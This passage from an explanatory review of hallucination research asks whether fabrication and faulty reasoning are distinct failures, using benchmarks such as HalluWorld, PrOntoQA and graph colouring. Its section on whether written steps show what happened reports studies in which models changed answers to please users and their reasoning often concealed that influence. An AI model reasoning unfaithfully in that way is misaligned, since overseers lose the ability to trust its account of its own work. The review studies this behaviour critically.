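Almost none of these results show how models handle sound questions. Every case in the study by Omar and colleagues contained an invention, so a model that doubted every unusual test would have looked excellent. If such cases are rare in practice, a prompt that makes a model more doubtful could easily do more harm than good. Suppose that 5% of cases contain an invented detail. Reducing GPT-4o's error rate on those cases from 53% to 23% would prevent 1.5 errors in every hundred cases. The same prompt would cause more errors than it prevented if it made the model wrongly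 reject a real test in more than about 1.6% of the 95 sound cases.

Madiraju tested a defence that instructed the model to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Gemma-4-E2B's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%. The labels were also meant to help it reject contradictory questions, but the share it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. These results come from one prompt on one small model, which may have struggled with the extra task.

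Further training had the opposite effect on valid problems. Petrov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples drawn from a pool of about 13,000. Nine tenths showed good replies to false statements, and the rest were valid problems, included so that the model wouldn't learn to reject everything. Its success rate on the original problems rose from 33.6% to 37.9%, and its rate of false proofs fell from 55.5% to 50.9%. The margins of error overlap for both changes, so the training may have had little real effect, but there is no sign that it made the model reject valid problems.

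## Whether fabrication and faulty reasoning are different failures

BrokenMath, the test with false theorems, doesn't separate proofs that rely on a made-up lemma from proofs that make an invalid inference. The difference matters for prevention because a search can expose a made-up lemma, while finding an invalid inference requires checking the steps of the proof.

Researchers disagree about whether fabrication and faulty reasoning are different failures. Some classify errors by their source, while others put them all under a single definition. Several experiments also suggest that one failure often causes the other.

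### Sorting errors by their source

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factual error by what an answer should be checked against. An answer is a factual error if it conflicts with the world, and a hallucination if it conflicts with the model's training data or the text in the prompt. If a model's training data ends before the Paris Olympics and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, it has made a factual error but hasn't hallucinated. The paper also doesn't regard TruthfulQA, a well-known test built on popular misconceptions, as a hallucination test, because a model that repeats a misconception may have learned it accurately from its training data.

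Outsiders can rarely apply this standard directly, because companies seldom publish their training text. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most developers include it in theirs.

Their scheme also doesn't separate fabrication from faulty reasoning. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it conflicts with the prompt and extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data. In the stones game, the illegal gift is intrinsic because it contradicts a stated rule. The invented rule that seven stones wins could be either, because intrinsic hallucinations include anything the prompt doesn't support, and extrinsic ones are those that the prompt neither supports nor refutes.

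Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUGUARD*, make a distinction closer to the one between fabrication and reasoning error. They separate data-driven hallucinations, which come from flawed or missing knowledge, from reasoning-driven ones, which come from failures while the model is writing its answer, such as a logical slip in a long solution. They report how often each type occurred on two benchmarks.

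| Benchmark | Errors | Reasoning-driven | Data-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (following instructions) | 3,499 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 1,985 | 98.1% | 1.9% |

If these figures are right, missing knowledge causes few errors on either benchmark. But Zeng and colleagues don't explain who or what labelled the errors, by what criteria, or which models made them. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so the 1,985 wrong answers must come from several models or repeated attempts. The counts also don't add up, since 1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual ones make 1,965. The 19 may be a typing mistake for 39, which would give the right total. Mathematics problems usually contain most of the facts needed to solve them, so factual errors should be rare there under almost any labelling.

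The theory behind the two categories draws the line somewhere else. It starts from the inequality

‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − ū‖ + ‖u − ū‖

where u* is the correct answer, u is the model's answer and ū is the average of the answers it would give over many attempts. All three are points in a space of meanings, and the bars stand for distance. Zeng and colleagues call ‖u* − ū‖ the data-driven part of the error and ‖u − ū‖ the reasoning-driven part.

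This formula separates consistent errors from inconsistent ones, and a fabrication can be either. Suppose Ana has 7 stones but a model always answers 8. Its average answer is also 8, so the formula counts the whole error as data-driven, although the mistake is in the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts. Because those answers vary, the formula attributes part of the error to reasoning, although there was nothing to reason about.

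Zeng and colleagues' detector, which scores how likely an answer is to be wrong, provides some evidence for two kinds of error. The data-driven part of its score had a correlation of 0.84 on SQuAD, a reading test, and 0.42 on MATH-500, while the reasoning-driven part had correlations of 0.39 and 0.88. But the two benchmarks differ in many ways besides the kind of error they produce, including answer length.

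An example from Zeng and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell fabrication from faulty reasoning. John saves $3 a day for four weeks and buys a $12 toy, which leaves $72. The model turned "4 weeks" into "40 days", multiplied 40 by 3 to get 120, and answered $108. Zeng and colleagues say the error began with the 40 days and reasoning then amplified it. The 40 days could be a fabricated fact or a failed attempt to multiply 4 by 7, but every calculation after it was correct.

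### One definition for both

Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who studies general knowledge would call it correct. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, use this example to argue that researchers should state their standard of truth before they count anything. Their definition requires three things:

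- a reference world, W, made up of possible states, the history of the interaction and the rules that limit which states are allowed
- a view, V, which is the part of that world the model can see
- a conflict policy, P, which settles which source to follow when two disagree

With these in place, a truth function T labels each claim c as true, false or unknown. An answer y to an input x contains a hallucination if

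T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y)

where C(y) is the set of claims in the answer that the user can see.

In the stones game, a state is the number of stones each player holds and whose turn it is. The history includes the first two moves, and the model can see all of the user's rules. A sensible conflict policy would put those rules above anything the model has learned about other games. The researcher must also decide whether the game might have rules that the user hasn't mentioned.

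| Claim | If the rules are complete | If there may be other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Seven stones wins. | False | Unknown |
| Whoever takes the last stone wins. | False | Unknown |
| The game has a Keeper's clause. | False | Unknown |
| Ana has 8 stones. | False | False |
| Ana may give Ben a stone. | False | False |

If the rules are complete, all five claims are hallucinations, including the two reasoning errors. If there may be other rules, the reasoning errors are still hallucinations but the fabrications aren't, because a claim isn't false just because its truth is unknown. This is a strange result for a definition of hallucination, since most people would have made-up rules in mind.

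Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model says that Freedonia, the country in a Marx Brothers film, has two million people. They label this claim unknown. Researchers who test models on invented games can avoid this problem by specifying that the game has no rules beyond the stated ones. Liu and colleagues set a similar limit in an example about a web page, where a button exists only if it is in the page's code.

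The conflict policy also determines whether the Keeper's clause is part of the game. If a user's latest message overrides the earlier ones, mentioning the clause could be enough to add it, and Ana would then have 9 stones. The definition doesn't settle whether a model should accommodate the user, but it requires researchers to choose an answer and report it.

Liu and colleagues don't count planning errors or incentive errors as hallucinations. In a planning error, the model has the facts right but chooses a bad action. In an incentive error, it may be uncertain but has been trained to sound confident. Their formula can't exclude incentive errors, however, because it depends only on the claims in the answer, and a wrong birthday is equally false whether the model guessed it or learned it incorrectly. The illegal gift is also difficult to classify. The move is a planning error, since the model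 had just written that Ana must pass, but the statement that Ana can make this move is a false claim.

The definition is therefore more useful for building tests than for explaining errors. A program that contains the whole reference world can label claims without a human judge. HalluWorld, a benchmark by the same researchers, is based on this idea.

### Edges that were not in the graph

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, found that an invented fact can make a conclusion wrong. They used graph colouring, a puzzle in which points joined by lines, called edges, must be coloured so that no edge connects two points of the same colour.

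In one version of the prompts, the points were guests at a party who didn't want to wear the same colour as a friend. If Alice is friends with Bob and Bob is friends with Carol, two colours are enough, because Alice and Carol can match. If Alice and Carol are friends too, the group needs three.

The main test used 500 random graphs with eight points and four colours, of which 306 had a solution. Every prompt listed all the edges. The six reasoning models were OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received every graph five times as a mathematics problem and five times as a problem about a party.

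Nearly all the models erred mostly by calling solvable graphs impossible. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning sometimes mentioned edges that weren't in the prompt, which suggested an explanation. Heyman and Zylberberg searched the models' reasoning and explanations for such edges, then checked whether adding them would have made each graph impossible. The table shows the two highest shares they highlight and the lowest.

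| Model and version of the prompt | False "impossible" answers | Correct if the invented edges were real |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, party | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 39 | 33 (85%) |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta at low effort, mathematics | 143 | 17 (12%) |

The real shares may be higher, because the search probably missed some invented edges. The researchers couldn't check o1-mini or the lower settings of o3-mini, because their responses contained too little explanation.

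A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that didn't rely on it. The models had invented some edges much more often than others. The most common was usually the edge between the last two points, 6 and 7, or between George and Heather at the party. The researchers made 400 solvable graphs that would become unsolvable if this edge were added, and 400 other solvable graphs with the same numbers of edges for comparison. Almost all the models made more mistakes on the graphs that the added edge would make unsolvable.

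This is good evidence that invented edges cause wrong answers. Those graphs might also be harder for another reason, since points 6 and 7 must have the same colour in every solution. Graphs built in the same way around an edge that models seldom invent would test this. In a separate experiment, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on graphs that were harder to colour one point at a time, so that kind of difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

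An invented edge is a fabrication, but the deduction that follows can be valid. Someone who saw only the answer "Impossible" would probably conclude that the model was bad at logic. Fabrication doesn't explain every mistake. Most of Grok's false "impossible" answers at low effort had no detected invented edge that would account for them. Many other replies contained an invented edge but still gave the right answer, sometimes because the model corrected the mistake and sometimes because the edge made no difference.

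None of the three main explanations accounts well for these edges. The prompt contained the whole graph, so the model had no missing information to guess, and the user never suggested them. Familiarity doesn't obviously explain them, since 6 and 7 are no more familiar a pair than 0 and 1. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may confuse the prompt with their own earlier reasoning, or mix up high-numbered points.

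More reasoning greatly reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made almost no mistakes on the eight-point graphs. On graphs with 12 points and six colours, they gave wrong answers at most a few percent of the time, again mostly by calling solvable graphs impossible. Invented edges explained most of these answers, except for Grok 3 Mini on the mathematics version, where they explained 9 of 24.

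### Getting a known fact wrong

Models can also misstate facts from memory in the middle of a solution, even when they get the same facts right in isolation. In July 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* by giving 2,500 problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. When an answer was wrong, a much larger model identified the faulty step and judged whether it conflicted with the context or stated a false fact. If the step stated a false fact, the larger model wrote a standalone question about that fact and put it to the small model.

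The researchers repeated the analysis of the same solutions with another judge.

| Result | Judged by Qwen3-235B | Judged by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Conflict with the context | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| False fact, also wrong when asked alone | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| False fact, right when asked alone | 22.8% | 21.0% |

In 68% of the wrong answers according to Qwen3-235B, and 59% according to GPT-OSS-120B, the model got a fact wrong that it could state correctly when asked separately. Similarly, in the experiment with pairs of scientists, models often chose the wrong person after answering both factual checks correctly.

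These percentages probably include some ordinary reasoning errors. The judge had only two labels for a faulty step, "conflict with the context" and "false fact", so it had to give one of them to an invalid inference. In mathematics, a "false fact" may also be a calculation error, such as 7 × 8 = 54, rather than a fabrication.

Chance could also explain some of the difference. If a model gets a fact right four times out of five, it will sometimes get it wrong during a solution and then right when asked again. Researchers could measure this by having the model repeat the step several times in its original context.

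Hu, Hu and colleagues have separate evidence that context interferes. When they added irrelevant conditions to school word problems without changing the answers, the model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1%, and that of a reasoning version of the same model fell from 94.8% to 81.5%. The extra conditions may have disturbed the models' calculations or their understanding of the question, so this test doesn't show that they misremembered facts.

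They then trained the model to favour steps that agreed with its other attempts at the same problem. Errors on facts it could state in isolation fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all answers, while the other two kinds of error barely changed. This suggests that many of the errors varied between attempts, which is consistent with both interference from context and chance. All of these results come from models with 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

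### Inventing facts to support a conclusion

A model can also invent facts because of where its reasoning is heading. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, using questions about the technical documents that specify internet protocols. Some of the questions contained about three planted false statements each.

In the cases that ended in a hallucinated answer, the model had adopted only 26% of the planted errors, corrected 29% and rejected 45%. But its reasoning also contained an average of 5.3 false facts of its own. Sometimes it recognised that a planted statement was false, then made up other facts that fitted what the question implied. The open models in BrokenMath did something similar with theorems that their own algebra had refuted.

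Rechecking didn't reliably remove the errors. Each key false claim appeared about twice in the reasoning, and the model often became more confident in the claims as it rechecked them. Lu and colleagues kept only questions that gave consistent results over repeated attempts, so their figures describe clear cases of the problem and don't measure how common it is.

An answer can contain both fabrication and reasoning errors, in either order, so these labels fit individual steps better than whole answers. To tell the two failures apart, a researcher has to see the steps and know which facts the model was given.

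### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Studies that report only final results usually combine the two failures in one figure, which they calculate in different ways. The table lists some of the rates mentioned so far. Bang and colleagues call their measure for nonexistent things a false acceptance rate, but it serves the same purpose.

| Source | What counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Wrong answers | Questions not answered correctly |
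| Bang and colleagues, Wikipedia questions | Wrong or unverifiable answers | Questions the model answered |
| Bang and colleagues, nonexistent things | Replies that treat the thing as real | All questions |
| *PhantomBench* | Replies that don't abstain | All questions |
| Omar and colleagues | Replies that elaborate on an invented medical detail | All replies |
| Dasu and colleagues | Code that relies on something nonexistent or untrue | Requests that nobody could fulfil |
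| Lu and colleagues | False claims | All claims in the reasoning |

Rates from different rows can't be compared directly. Even for the same answers, the choice of what to divide by can reverse a ranking. Bang and colleagues' results on Wikipedia questions are detailed enough to calculate three different rates for each model.

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong, out of questions answered | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
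|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 43.3% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the highest rate of the three if only answered questions count, and the lowest by both other methods. It declined so many questions that it had few chances to be wrong, and it got only 8.7% of all questions right. GPT-4o's rate is slightly lower than Llama 3.1 8B's by Bang and colleagues' method, but about ten times as high by Artificial Analysis's method.

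The choice of questions can matter as much as the formula. Bang and colleagues made up species and medicines by mixing parts of real names, and GPT-4o treated 66% of them as real. It accepted only 19% of the businesses, events and products that other language models made up.

Counting claims instead of answers makes an even bigger difference. When Lu and colleagues' model answered correctly, only 0.68% of the claims in its reasoning were false. But that averaged 0.25 false claims per chain of reasoning, so up to a quarter of the chains could have contained one. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, each chain with a false claim would count as a hallucination if the user could see it, even though the final answer was correct.

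## Tests that separate fabrication from reasoning error

Researchers tell fabrication from faulty reasoning by building a small world whose rules they know completely. They choose which parts of it to show the model, and a program checks the model's claims against that world.

For each step of an answer, the program needs to know whether the premises have support and whether the conclusion follows from them.

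| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Premises supported | Correct step | Reasoning error |
| A premise unsupported | Fabrication | Both |

In the stones game, "seven stones wins, and Ana has seven, so Ana wins" is valid reasoning from a fabricated premise. The illegal gift, by contrast, contradicts premises that the rules support.

### Proofs about invented categories

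*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, an early test of this kind that uses categories with invented names like "wumpus". A question might state that every wumpus is a tumpus, every tumpus is a zumpus, no tumpus is red, and Max is a wumpus. The model has to say whether Max is red and write out its reasoning.

Every proof uses a single rule of logic: if every A is a B, and x is an A, then x is a B. A program writes the questions in very simple sentences, so it can also translate the model's sentences back into logic and check each step. It distinguishes three main kinds of step:

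- A valid step follows from what came before, such as "Max is a tumpus".
- A misleading step is also valid but leads away from the goal. "Max is a zumpus" is true and says nothing about whether he is red.
- An invalid step doesn't follow from anything stated.

The program also recognises implied rules. "Every wumpus is a zumpus" isn't in the question, but it follows from two rules there. A program that only searched the question for matching sentences would wrongly label it a fabrication.

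The invalid steps include both fabrications and reasoning errors. In Saparov and He's example, the question includes the rule that every cat is a carnivore, and the model writes that every carnivore is a cat. Nobody gave the model that rule, but it also reverses a stated rule, which is a well-known mistake in logic.

One study tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI's models of 2022. On the longest proofs about invented categories, which took five steps, 93.2% of the best model's steps were valid by the simple rule, 2.4% needed a further rule of logic, and 5.9% were invalid. These published shares add up to 101.5%, so at least one of them is wrong. The model's main weakness was planning. When a proof failed, the first departure from the correct path was usually a misleading step, a correct but useless deduction from which the model often couldn't recover.

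These questions are easy for current models. In September 2026, Hu, Yang and colleagues reported in *LogicTrack* that GPT-5-nano answered 100% of their PrOntoQA questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 answered 99%.

### Checking reasoning in ordinary language

PrOntoQA's program can parse only the simple sentences that PrOntoQA generates. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to ordinary text by having a language model translate each step into formal logic. A solver, a program that tests whether one formula follows from others, then checks the step. If the step doesn't follow, the system looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. A step that still fails is labelled contradictory, ungrounded (no suitable premise found) or untranslatable.

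"Ungrounded" is the closest of these to fabrication, but it can also include reasoning errors. In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, so he is at most 18 in 2023. Feng and colleagues write that their system would label the incorrect subtraction "at most 15" a contradiction. But the premise they supply only caps a person's age at the current year minus the birth year. A ten-year-old Charlie would satisfy both statements, so the solver would find the claim unproved, not contradictory. To label the error a contradiction, the system would also need a premise giving Charlie's minimum age.

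Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 80% of the tax law questions correctly, but only 15.2% of its chains of reasoning passed the check. Ungrounded steps were the most common failure across the datasets. Some of these steps were probably fine, since the language model used in the check can mistranslate a step or fail to find a premise that exists.

LogicTrack checks each step as the model writes it and sends the model back if the step's score is too low. The score is

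score = λ · fidelity + (1 − λ) · verification

where λ sets how much each part counts. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the question or from acceptable common sense and are consistent with one another, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or can't read the translation, and something in between if the solver can't decide. A fabricated rule should therefore lower fidelity, and a reasoning error should lower verification. Someone studying the two failures would want the two parts reported separately, because the sum hides which one was low.

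Without the backtracking, 11% of GPT-5-nano's steps on PrOntoQA and 64% of Gemini 2.5's failed the solver's check. Gemini still got 99% of the answers right, so errors in the translation or the solver are a more likely cause of its high failure rate than bad reasoning. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) describes a similar problem with proofs written by people. Its check uses only the premises that the writer cited for a step, so a sound step can fail because the writer forgot to cite one.

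### One world with two sets of names

A model that fails in an invented world may be reasoning badly, or it may lack facts that it would normally remember. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, separated these causes by writing the same documents twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The facts connect in the same way in both worlds, so the questions require the same reasoning. The advantage from memory is then

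KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is the model's score in the world with real names and P_S its score in the renamed one.

Some questions required combining two to four facts, such as identifying the person someone's birthplace is named after. Without any documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 with real names and almost 0 with invented ones. When the researchers supplied the documents containing the answer, mixed with irrelevant ones, the gap disappeared, and some models did better with the invented names. The models could evidently combine unfamiliar facts about as well as familiar ones when the documents supplied them.

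Finding the facts was harder. A single automatic search improved scores in both worlds but widened GPT-5-mini's gap between them by 4 points, because it worked less well with invented names. Letting the model alternate between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 points compared with having no documents.

### HalluWorld

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, turned their unified definition of hallucination into a benchmark, published in May 2026. It uses three kinds of world:

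- Gridworlds are small maps with objects, doors, fire and floods. There are 33 levels and 839 questions.
- The chess positions come from real puzzles, followed by 14 random legal moves so that the model can't rely on having seen the position before. There are 350 questions.
- The terminal tasks are records of an AI agent typing commands on a Linux computer. There are 529 questions about 110 tasks.

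The researchers call their questions probes and use five types. Perceptual probes ask about something directly visible, such as the number of blue balls on a map. Memory probes require keeping track of changes, such as a river carrying objects away from where an old notice places them. Causal probes ask what will result from an action or event, such as which squares a flood will have covered a few steps later. Uncertainty probes ask about things the model may have no way of knowing, such as the contents of a sealed room. Chess has no probes of this type because the board always shows the whole position. Compound probes combine information from several places.

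The table shows the share of wrong answers for two models with medium thinking, which let them reason at moderate length before answering. The chess results come from the version without an added line of text describing the position.

| Probe | GPT-5.5, grid | GPT-5.5, chess | GPT-5.5, terminal | Claude Opus 4.6, grid | Claude Opus 4.6, chess | Claude Opus 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
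| Perceptual | 0.4% | 0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Memory | 5.9% | 0% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 10.2% |
| Causal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 10.4% |
| Uncertainty | 0.1% | – | 23.1% | 3.4% | – | 39.4% |
| Compound | 2.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 9.4% |

GPT-5.5 was the newest model tested, so these results don't cover the leading models of December 2026.

In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 almost never claimed to know something it couldn't have known, but it got a quarter of the causal probes wrong. In the terminal tasks, the pattern was reversed. If a single weakness caused both fabrication and reasoning errors, the two would probably have risen and fallen together.

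However, probes with the same label differ a lot between worlds. A causal probe in a gridworld involves made-up physics, while one in a terminal involves commands that programmers use every day. The gridworld uncertainty probes also accept "can't determine" as a standard answer, which may make abstaining easier. Even GPT-4o-mini, which got 34.9% of the gridworld perceptual probes wrong, missed only 5.1% of the uncertainty probes.

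The terminal probes are less obvious. In one record, a script loaded training data just to count the examples, then saved a model file without training. The probe asks whether the saved file contains the results of training on that data. Someone who saw that the script ran and produced a file could easily say yes, but the record contradicts this.

The probe types don't correspond exactly to fabrication and reasoning error. A wrong answer to an uncertainty probe is often a fabrication, because the model states something it has no grounds for. A wrong answer to a causal probe could be either. For example, two gridworld levels have the same layout, but on one a gate stays open once triggered, and on the other it locks again when the key is removed. A model that gets this wrong may have reasoned badly from what it saw, or it may have assumed a rule from another game. Liu and colleagues score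 only the final answer, so their results can't show which.

### Trust in written notices

Some gridworld levels contain a notice or signpost with false information, and the scoring rule requires the model to rely on its own observations instead. On one level, a sign made three false claims about a room in plain view, and even strong models sometimes relied on the sign. Liu and colleagues conclude that models consistently give written statements more weight than their own observations.

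They also report that, on the level where the gate stays open, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with a notice correctly stating that the gate stays open than with no notice. The table shows the share of wrong answers on that level and on a version with a false notice. Only GPT-5.5 and o3 used extended thinking.

| Model | No notice | Accurate notice | False notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.4% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
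| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 35.7% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.3% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| o3 | 18.8% | 13.7% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7% | 8.8% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o-mini's results are consistent with a model that treats every notice as true, but the pattern across the 15 models and settings tested is much less clear. Five did worse with the accurate notice than with no notice, eight did better and two did the same. Nine did better with the false notice than with the accurate one, which treating every notice as true can't explain. The probes at the false-notice level may also not exactly match those at the other levels.

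In an invented game, where the written rules are the authority, a tendency to trust written statements would often be useful.

### Longer reasoning and unequal limits

In the gridworlds, extended thinking lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on perceptual probes from 2.8% to 1.1% but raised those on causal probes from 19.7% to 24.0%. Opus 4.6's errors changed in the same way, while GPT-5.5's barely changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model predicting future events more chances to make up intermediate states. If so, some of the causal errors begin as fabrications, but they didn't check the written reasoning for invented states.

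In the terminal tasks, more thinking mostly helped. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose steadily from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5 rose from 86.4% without thinking to 94.9% at the low setting, and higher settings added little. On the uncertainty probes, GPT-5.5 showed no steady trend, scoring 80.8% without thinking, 76.9% at medium and 84.3% at high.

The largest improvement was in chess, where GPT-5.5's overall error rate was 48.3% without thinking and 0.3% with it. But models without thinking could write at most 256 tokens, while thinking models had about 16,000. In one chess probe, the model must count how many pieces of one colour were captured over 25 to 88 moves without seeing a board, and 256 tokens leave little room to keep track. The terminal tasks had the same limits, and Liu and colleagues describe the gap between thinking and standard models on those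 tasks as an upper bound on the real difference in ability.

The limits don't explain the gridworld result, because the models with less room did better there on causal probes.

Many of the chess probes are also yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece is defended. GPT-4o got 51.3% of the perceptual ones wrong, about the rate expected from random guessing. Calling this a 51.3% hallucination rate makes guessing sound like a firm false belief.

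### Scoring the stones game

The same method works for the stones game. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times what happens after Ana and Ben have each taken 2 stones, and the model is right 70 times. Of the 30 wrong answers, 12 cite a rule that wasn't given, 10 miscount the stones and 8 misapply a stated rule.

The fabrication rate is then 12% and the reasoning error rate is 18%, where a single hallucination rate would be 30%.

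To assign these labels, a program needs the stated rules and the correct number of stones after each move. Like PrOntoQA's program, it also needs to recognise what the rules imply, which here includes the deadlock. If an answer contains several mistakes, the program should label the first, because the later ones may depend on it.

The labels still don't prove what caused the errors. To test them, the researcher can change one thing in the prompt and ask another 100 times. One version repeats the rules just before the question and says that there are no others. Another tells the model that Ana and Ben now hold 7 stones each. If the labels are right, the results might look like this (again with invented numbers):

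| Version of the prompt | Rule not given | Miscount | Rule misapplied | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| Rules repeated | 3 | 10 | 7 | 20 |
| Count supplied | 12 | 1 | 8 | 21 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 7 | 11 |

Repeating the rules removes most of the invented ones but doesn't help the model add 5 and 2. The miscounts disappear when the model is given the count, but it can still invent rules. The misapplied rules remain in every version because the model already had both the rule and the count and still drew the wrong conclusion.

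Other results would cast doubt on the labels. If supplying the count also reduced the invented rules from 12 to 5, miscounting would have caused some of those inventions. For example, a model that miscounted Ana's stones as 8 might have made up a rule about what a player with more than 7 must do. If repeating the rules reduced the misapplied ones from 8 to 1, the model would probably have lost track of the rule about passing, even though it had written that rule down earlier in the answer.

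A hundred answers per version are enough to detect only large changes. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between 12% and 3% is about 3.7 percentage points, so a drop of 9 points is unlikely to be chance. The drop from 8 misapplied rules to 7 could easily be chance. The researcher should also test a version with an irrelevant addition of the same length, in case any extra text before the question changes the answers.

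### Whether written steps show what happened

All of these labels depend on what the model writes, which may leave out what determined its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, some with a planted hint, such as a sign that the user preferred a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning described the hint's influence.

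The share of cases where it did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints about the user's opinion, the overall share was 53.9%. An earlier study that Young cites found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

A model that accepts the Keeper's clause to please the user could therefore write an ordinary-looking argument for it that never mentions the user. The program would correctly record a fabricated rule but would not show why the model fabricated it. The label would still be useful, since a made-up rule misleads readers who rely on it, whatever the model's reason for inventing it.

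A study that examined only the answers shown to the user would miss most of the cases where the models acknowledged the hint. By a keyword search, about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning acknowledged it, compared with 28.6% of the answers.

A more direct test is to change a written step and see whether the answer changes. Young describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The effect on the answers varied a lot between tasks. In the stones game, a researcher could change Ana's 7 stones to 6 in the written reasoning and let the model continue. If the model still concluded that she must pass, the written count evidently hadn't determined the conclusion.

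Heyman and Zylberberg's specially built graphs avoided the problem, because the effect of an invented edge showed in the final answers alone.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, instead examined the model's internal activity. At each layer, one can calculate which next token the model would favour if it stopped there. For each step of reasoning, they compute

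R = average of JSD(q_N, q_j)

over the tokens in the step and a set of late layers j. Here q_j is the list of probabilities for the next token at layer j, and q_N is the final list. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two such lists differ and is 0 if they are identical. A low R means that the model's prediction hardly changed in the late layers, which the researchers interpret as shallow pattern-matching.

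In a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, steps misled by an irrelevant phrase in a mathematics problem had lower scores. But very high scores often marked steps that replaced a correct result with a wrong one. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee good reasoning, and the score doesn't distinguish an invented premise from a bad inference. GPT-4o labelled the misled steps, so the evidence depends partly on the accuracy of its labels.

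### When the judge is a model

Model judges can disagree badly about written reasoning. In earlier work that Young summarises, three automatic methods classified the same 10,276 cases. Their estimates of how often models admitted that a hint had influenced them differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. BullshitBench's judges, which had an easier task, reached 0.80 on a similar scale.

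Building a world with known rules is meant to avoid this problem, and it does in the gridworlds and chess, where a program calculates the correct answers. The terminal tasks rely more on a model, because GPT-5.4 wrote the probes from records of the computer's files and then rated whether each had a clear answer. A program scores the replies, but any mistake in GPT-5.4's answer key would count as a hallucination by the model being tested.

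### From small worlds to conversations

Results from a small world can depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. In the main gridworld test, GPT-5.5 got 5.0% of the probes wrong. Liu and colleagues also asked questions along an agent's route through nearly all the same levels. GPT-5.5 got 27.4% of these wrong when they were part of the running conversation, and 40.7% when it received the same observations without that conversation. Changing how the questions were asked affected the error rate far more than most changes of model did.

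The worlds are also much simpler than most conversations. Saparov and He used one rule of logic and proofs of at most five steps, and they note that longer proofs and more complex sentences might give different results. Gu and colleagues likewise warn that results could differ in worlds built another way.

In all of these tests, the researchers fix the rules before asking a question. Someone inventing a game can change the rules with every message, so a program would have to keep updating its copy.
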